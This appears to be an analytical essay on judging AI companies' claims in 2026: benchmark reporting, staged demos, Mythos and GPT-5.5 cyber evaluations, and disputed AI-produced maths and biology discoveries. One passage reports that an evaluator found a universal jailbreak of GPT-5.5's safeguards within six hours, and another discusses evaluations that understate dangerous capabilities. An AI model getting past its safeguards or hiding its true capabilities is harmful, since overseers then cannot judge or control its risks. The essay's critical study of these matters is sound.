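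The missing documentation matters more. Reuel and Hardy found that the system card did not give even the number of items in the hallucination test, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a standard error for the 4.2%. The system card does have a change log, where OpenAI (2026) recorded changes such as a correction to Astra's health scores on 22 September. But Forlini needed archived copies to find the changes to the launch post.

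### From puzzle games to the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but neither headline included that caveat.

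The best evidence for the claim was ARC-AGI-3, where Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This result is relevant because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and co-founder Mike Knoop thought the evidence did not yet justify the label. Extrapolating from puzzle games to most economically valuable work is like extrapolating from mice to patients.

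A near-perfect score on the benchmark does not show how much of the ability belongs to the model rather than to the harness. In August, Nvidia built a harness that cleared every level of the benchmark's public set using Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called Astra a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Independent researchers went further, warning that the record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That objection doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because OpenAI changed two general settings there, and Astra's 62.7% without those changes was also a record.

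### What outsiders find when they repeat the tests

The companies' best defence is that anyone can test a released model within days, so outsiders would soon catch a company that invented a score. The research organisation Epoch AI checked published GPQA Diamond scores against its own runs, using one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
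| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large-scale inflation, at least on one benchmark, but weaker evidence against small-scale inflation. Mistral's figure came from a third party, but the other seven companies reported their own scores, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch's. The average gap for the seven was 1.1 points. That could be chance, but Epoch's standard errors of two to three points were too large to detect a gap of that size in any single model.

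Companies have more freedom to select favourable results in rankings that depend on votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of their models there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been, on average, about two standard errors above their true level. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

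Meta also advertised Llama 4 using the Arena rating of an experimental version it did not release. Outsiders noticed within days, as the defence predicts. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini reports.

Outside testers cannot repeat a company's internal benchmarks without the questions, and several of the safety and hallucination scores in the Astra post come from such tests. Independent results also tend to arrive after the first headlines. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an early look at Astra while sceptics did not, which is good marketing but often misleads.

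### When a low score is convenient

Companies can have an incentive to understate dangerous abilities, because a high score may oblige them to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. The safety reports that companies published in 2025 often failed to support their reassuring conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biological tests, and OpenAI considered the remaining test close to its ceiling. The company still judged that o3 fell below its "high" risk level, and did not explain what result would have changed that judgment.

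Test methods can understate a model's ability as easily as they can overstate it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for a model that had one attempt at each task in a test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better instructions and tools, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

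OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack and reported no significant effect. It had divided the task into five stages and treated each as a separate hypothesis, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that combining them gives a significant effect for experts.

### What peer review changed for DeepSeek-R1

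A journal can review a large language model if the company agrees. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a technical report in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. In response to comments from eight referees, the team added detail about the model's training data and safety tests, and removed some descriptions that made the model sound human. Rivals had suspected that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but the team told the referees that it had not.

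These changes improved disclosure and wording, but they came eight months after the release, by which time anyone could have downloaded R1 and tested it. Epoch's score for R1 was within 0.2 points of DeepSeek's, so outside testing could confirm the number without a referee, though it could not have revealed what was in the training data.

Promotional language also appears in peer-reviewed AI papers. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words in the abstracts of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, a faster rise than in preprints from other fields. Some of the increase may be fair, since AI improved a great deal in those years and a word count can't separate deserved praise from boasting.

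### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not test. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be too dangerous, and gave access only to selected organisations. Altman suggested that "fear-based marketing" was a good way to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Other sceptics suspected Anthropic of promoting a model that wasn't ready to build excitement before a share sale. But telling business customers that a product is dangerous is an unusual way to sell it.

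One of Anthropic's own results shows why people wanted an outside check. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced a working attack in 72% of attempts, compared with 1% for an earlier model. But the test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success dropped to 4.4%. Anthropic published both figures, but admirers of the model repeated the 72% figure.

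The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did have access to Mythos. In its tests that April, Mythos was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. The result confirmed an unusual ability but did not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. Later that month the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos but slightly worse, and OpenAI released a version to the public.

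By September OpenAI was issuing a similar warning. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the launch version refused to write attacks that exploit software flaws, and the company planned to loosen those limits only through a controlled access programme. Altman's criticism therefore looks weak as a claim about what Mythos could do. He may still be right about the motive, since a true warning can also be excellent publicity, and testing the model could not show why the warning was issued.

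The institute's work also shows how much outside evaluators depend on the company. The institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak while testing GPT-5.5, meaning a way to get past the model's safeguards on any forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the safeguards in the final version.

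## Staged demonstrations and announced AI discoveries

A promotional film usually shows only successes, unlike a benchmark score, which also counts failures. An unedited film of a robot folding a shirt proves that the robot folded that shirt once, but viewers can't tell how many attempts the company filmed first.

How much a filmed success shows depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a system succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A crew that films 20 attempts therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one good take. With 50 attempts, the chance is over 99%. The film would look the same as one of a system that almost never fails. It would still be useful evidence if no machine had done the task before, since it would show that the success rate is above zero.

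### Films that left something out

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. Google admitted to Bloomberg that it had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that Gemini had seen only stills.

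Google published the real prompts the same day in a post for developers, *How it's Made*. In the film, a person makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors one after another, and Gemini names the game. According to the post, Gemini received all three pictures together, with a hint that it was a game. This is much easier than following live video. In May 2024, Google showed a prototype that could discuss live video, and said it had filmed each part in a single take. The earlier film therefore showed an ability that Google later demonstrated, but it misled viewers about what Gemini could do at the time.

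In a June 2024 film, Apple showed its voice assistant, Siri, finding a flight in the user's email and working out when the plane would land. It later advertised such features with a new iPhone. In March 2025 Apple postponed them, and buyers sued for false advertising. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the film had shown working software that proved too unreliable to release. If so, the film accurately showed one successful attempt but misled viewers about how often the software worked.

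Some companies have also concealed human labour. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the rate of automation was effectively zero and workers in a Philippine call centre placed the orders.

That January the US Securities and Exchange Commission had settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The commission found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. It ordered Presto to stop such violations but imposed no fine. Both cases concerned factual statements to investors that company records could contradict. A company would probably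 be much harder to prosecute over a film that only suggests its system is reliable.

### Demonstrations with a success rate

Two robot tests published in November 2026 were more informative because they counted failures. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is impressive for a general-purpose robot, but one failure in every 25 attempts is probably too many for a factory to leave it unattended.

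The margin of error on a robot's success rate, like that on a benchmark score, depends on the number of attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 85% has a nearly one in ten chance of succeeding in at least 24 of 25 attempts.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A video showing only those successes would have hidden the 39 failures.

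### Four claims in one headline

An announced discovery is usually a single event, so it has no success rate to report. A headline such as "AI solves X" combines four claims: the result is true, it is new, the AI produced it without decisive human help, and it matters. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*). The site labelled a problem "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that were already published. Weil deleted the post.

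The solutions were correct, and GPT-5 had found them in existing papers that the list's maintainer had missed. Finding such papers is useful, and OpenAI could have announced the results of a literature search without embarrassment.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026 with another Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Its model showed that more pairs are possible than mathematicians had long assumed, though the exact maximum remains unknown. OpenAI released the proof with a companion paper by independent mathematicians. Experts had effectively peer reviewed the proof before the announcement, and Bloom was among those who checked it, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Another expert, Jacob Tsimerman, would have accepted the work for any journal "without hesitation", according to press coverage quoted by the blog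 New Savanna (2026).

### Navier–Stokes: is it true, and does it matter?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model had proved that blowup can happen.

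Reporters heard about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof on a press call before they could read it, as Stan (2026) complained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI's post, dated the same day as the article, came with a paper and a version of the proof written for Lean. The publicity preceded the release by hours at most, and outsiders then had everything they needed to check the mathematics.

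Lean is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It catches gaps that a referee might miss in a long proof, and anyone can rerun the check. OpenAI's interest in the result therefore doesn't affect the proof's correctness, and neither does its use of another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, to write the formal version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people must still confirm that Lean has verified the statement mathematicians meant to prove. That requires reading the definitions carefully, but it is far less work than refereeing more than a hundred pages.

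The official prize statement, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, offers four options. Options A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. OpenAI proved options C and D, which ask for a blowup and allow a smooth outside force.

But proving C doesn't disprove A, because the equations could blow up under a carefully designed force and still behave perfectly without one. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists wanted to know about the unforced case. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that "the Clay Problem is settled" but that the main problem was not.

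OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted that its result met the formal criteria. That seems unlikely, because option C explicitly allows a force.

The result may have little practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. Quanta Magazine expected no immediate practical consequences, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics. Both assessments are reasonable, because mathematicians don't usually judge a theorem by its uses.

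The Clay Mathematics Institute has been slower to give a verdict. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the institute's own evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". According to the website The Dreamers, the institute's rules for an award require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The earliest possible award is therefore in late 2028.

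### Navier–Stokes: whose result is it?

OpenAI's researchers guided the AI agents' work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, along with easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

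The researchers' decisions about where to direct the agents probably helped a great deal, though none of this amounts to a person supplying the proof. The basic strategy came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had spent years building outside forces that make fluid equations blow up, but the forces were not smooth enough for the prize. Fefferman called the pair the heroes of the story, and OpenAI's paper cites their work.

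The dispute concerns two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They were extending the same strategy with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and later realised the rumours were about this pair. The pair had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement and sooner than they wanted. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

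Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's private sessions with Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI answered that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before publication, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck admitted that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to the pair's but denied using their prompts or proofs.

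The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and OpenAI had assigned groups to all four options. But few people were working on the forced version, so the timing understandably made Buckmaster suspicious. Even if no data leaked, the rumour was probably valuable because it suggested that the problem was within reach.

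The two sides also disagree about their private conversations. In *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, Wright (2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that Bubeck proposed ways of sharing credit that left Alpöge out, and asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck apologised for the remark, calling it badly worded. In *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, The Next Web reports Bubeck's denial and says it has not verified either account.

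OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. As Popular AI (2026) noted in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the pair's private work. But nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it was copied.

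### The pattern that 950 agents found

Biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its new molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents propose ideas and human scientists test them, had made its first discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that 950 agents flagged a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme in 21 hours. It also reports that Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before, and called it "reminiscent" of the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

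Critics did not dispute that the pattern exists. The biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed his criticism. The comparison with CRISPR was therefore premature. But the agents had narrowed about 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying, which MIT Technology Review considered legitimate scientific work and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

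Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed the novelty, saying that Mestre's own team had already found the pattern. Mestre had regularly discussed work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned of the pattern that way. Anthropic denied this, but Mestre's team could still have found the pattern first. Anthropic's statement that the pattern was uncatalogued could also be true if Mestre's team had not published it. The controversy continued into October, when Hunt (2026) covered it in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

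### What the critics got right

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a joint statement titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao, one of the 25, invited others to sign (Tao, 2026), and within a week the statement had more than 7,000 signatures.

The 25 Fields medallists accepted that language models can now solve important open problems, according to the Chinese outlet Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They objected that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. They also complained that companies announce solutions too quickly to write them up properly, extract the new ideas and cite earlier work, which leads to serious problems of credit and plagiarism.

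Terence Tao separately warned, Wright reports, that a rumour alone can now prompt a huge AI effort on someone else's project, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge's rushed papers support the complaint about haste. In October 2026 OpenAI released some 700 AI-generated papers, and the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said they had "annihilated" his research field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). People need much longer to learn anything from 700 papers than a proof checker needs to process them.

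Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen argued that standards of understanding have always changed. Nguyen pointed out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and a classification theorem whose proof spans thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen has a professional interest in AI mathematics, but the examples are fair. They are a better answer to the worry about understanding than to the complaint about credit.

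In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of the industry, argued that experts who examined the summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they had seemed. They also argued that companies describe software as if it were a person to make it seem powerful and to avoid responsibility for what it does. The media, they said, repeat this language.

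The criticism of the language fits the biology announcement well. If Anthropic had presented Claude as a tool that helped its scientists screen candidates, it would probably have annoyed fewer biologists. The argument about novelty is weaker for Navier–Stokes. The strategy was old, but its inventors had not managed to make the force smooth, and Córdoba told Scientific American that a complete solution would be a big surprise.

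### VP ≠ VNP

A result that is even harder to dismiss as hype followed two months later. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s.

The conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-row grid with a, b in the first row and c, d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas become enormous for larger grids. The minus signs make a shortcut possible for the determinant, so a computer can find it in about n³ steps for a grid with n rows. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

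Both companies released versions of the proof for Lean, which settles whether the result is true. The result is also new, because specialists had worked on VP ≠ VNP for decades and would have known of an earlier proof, whereas the Erdős problems in Weil's post were obscure enough for solutions to go unnoticed. Lance Fortnow (2026), an expert in the field who had no part in the announcement, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show how much the companies' researchers guided the models, so outsiders still depend largely on what the companies disclose about that.
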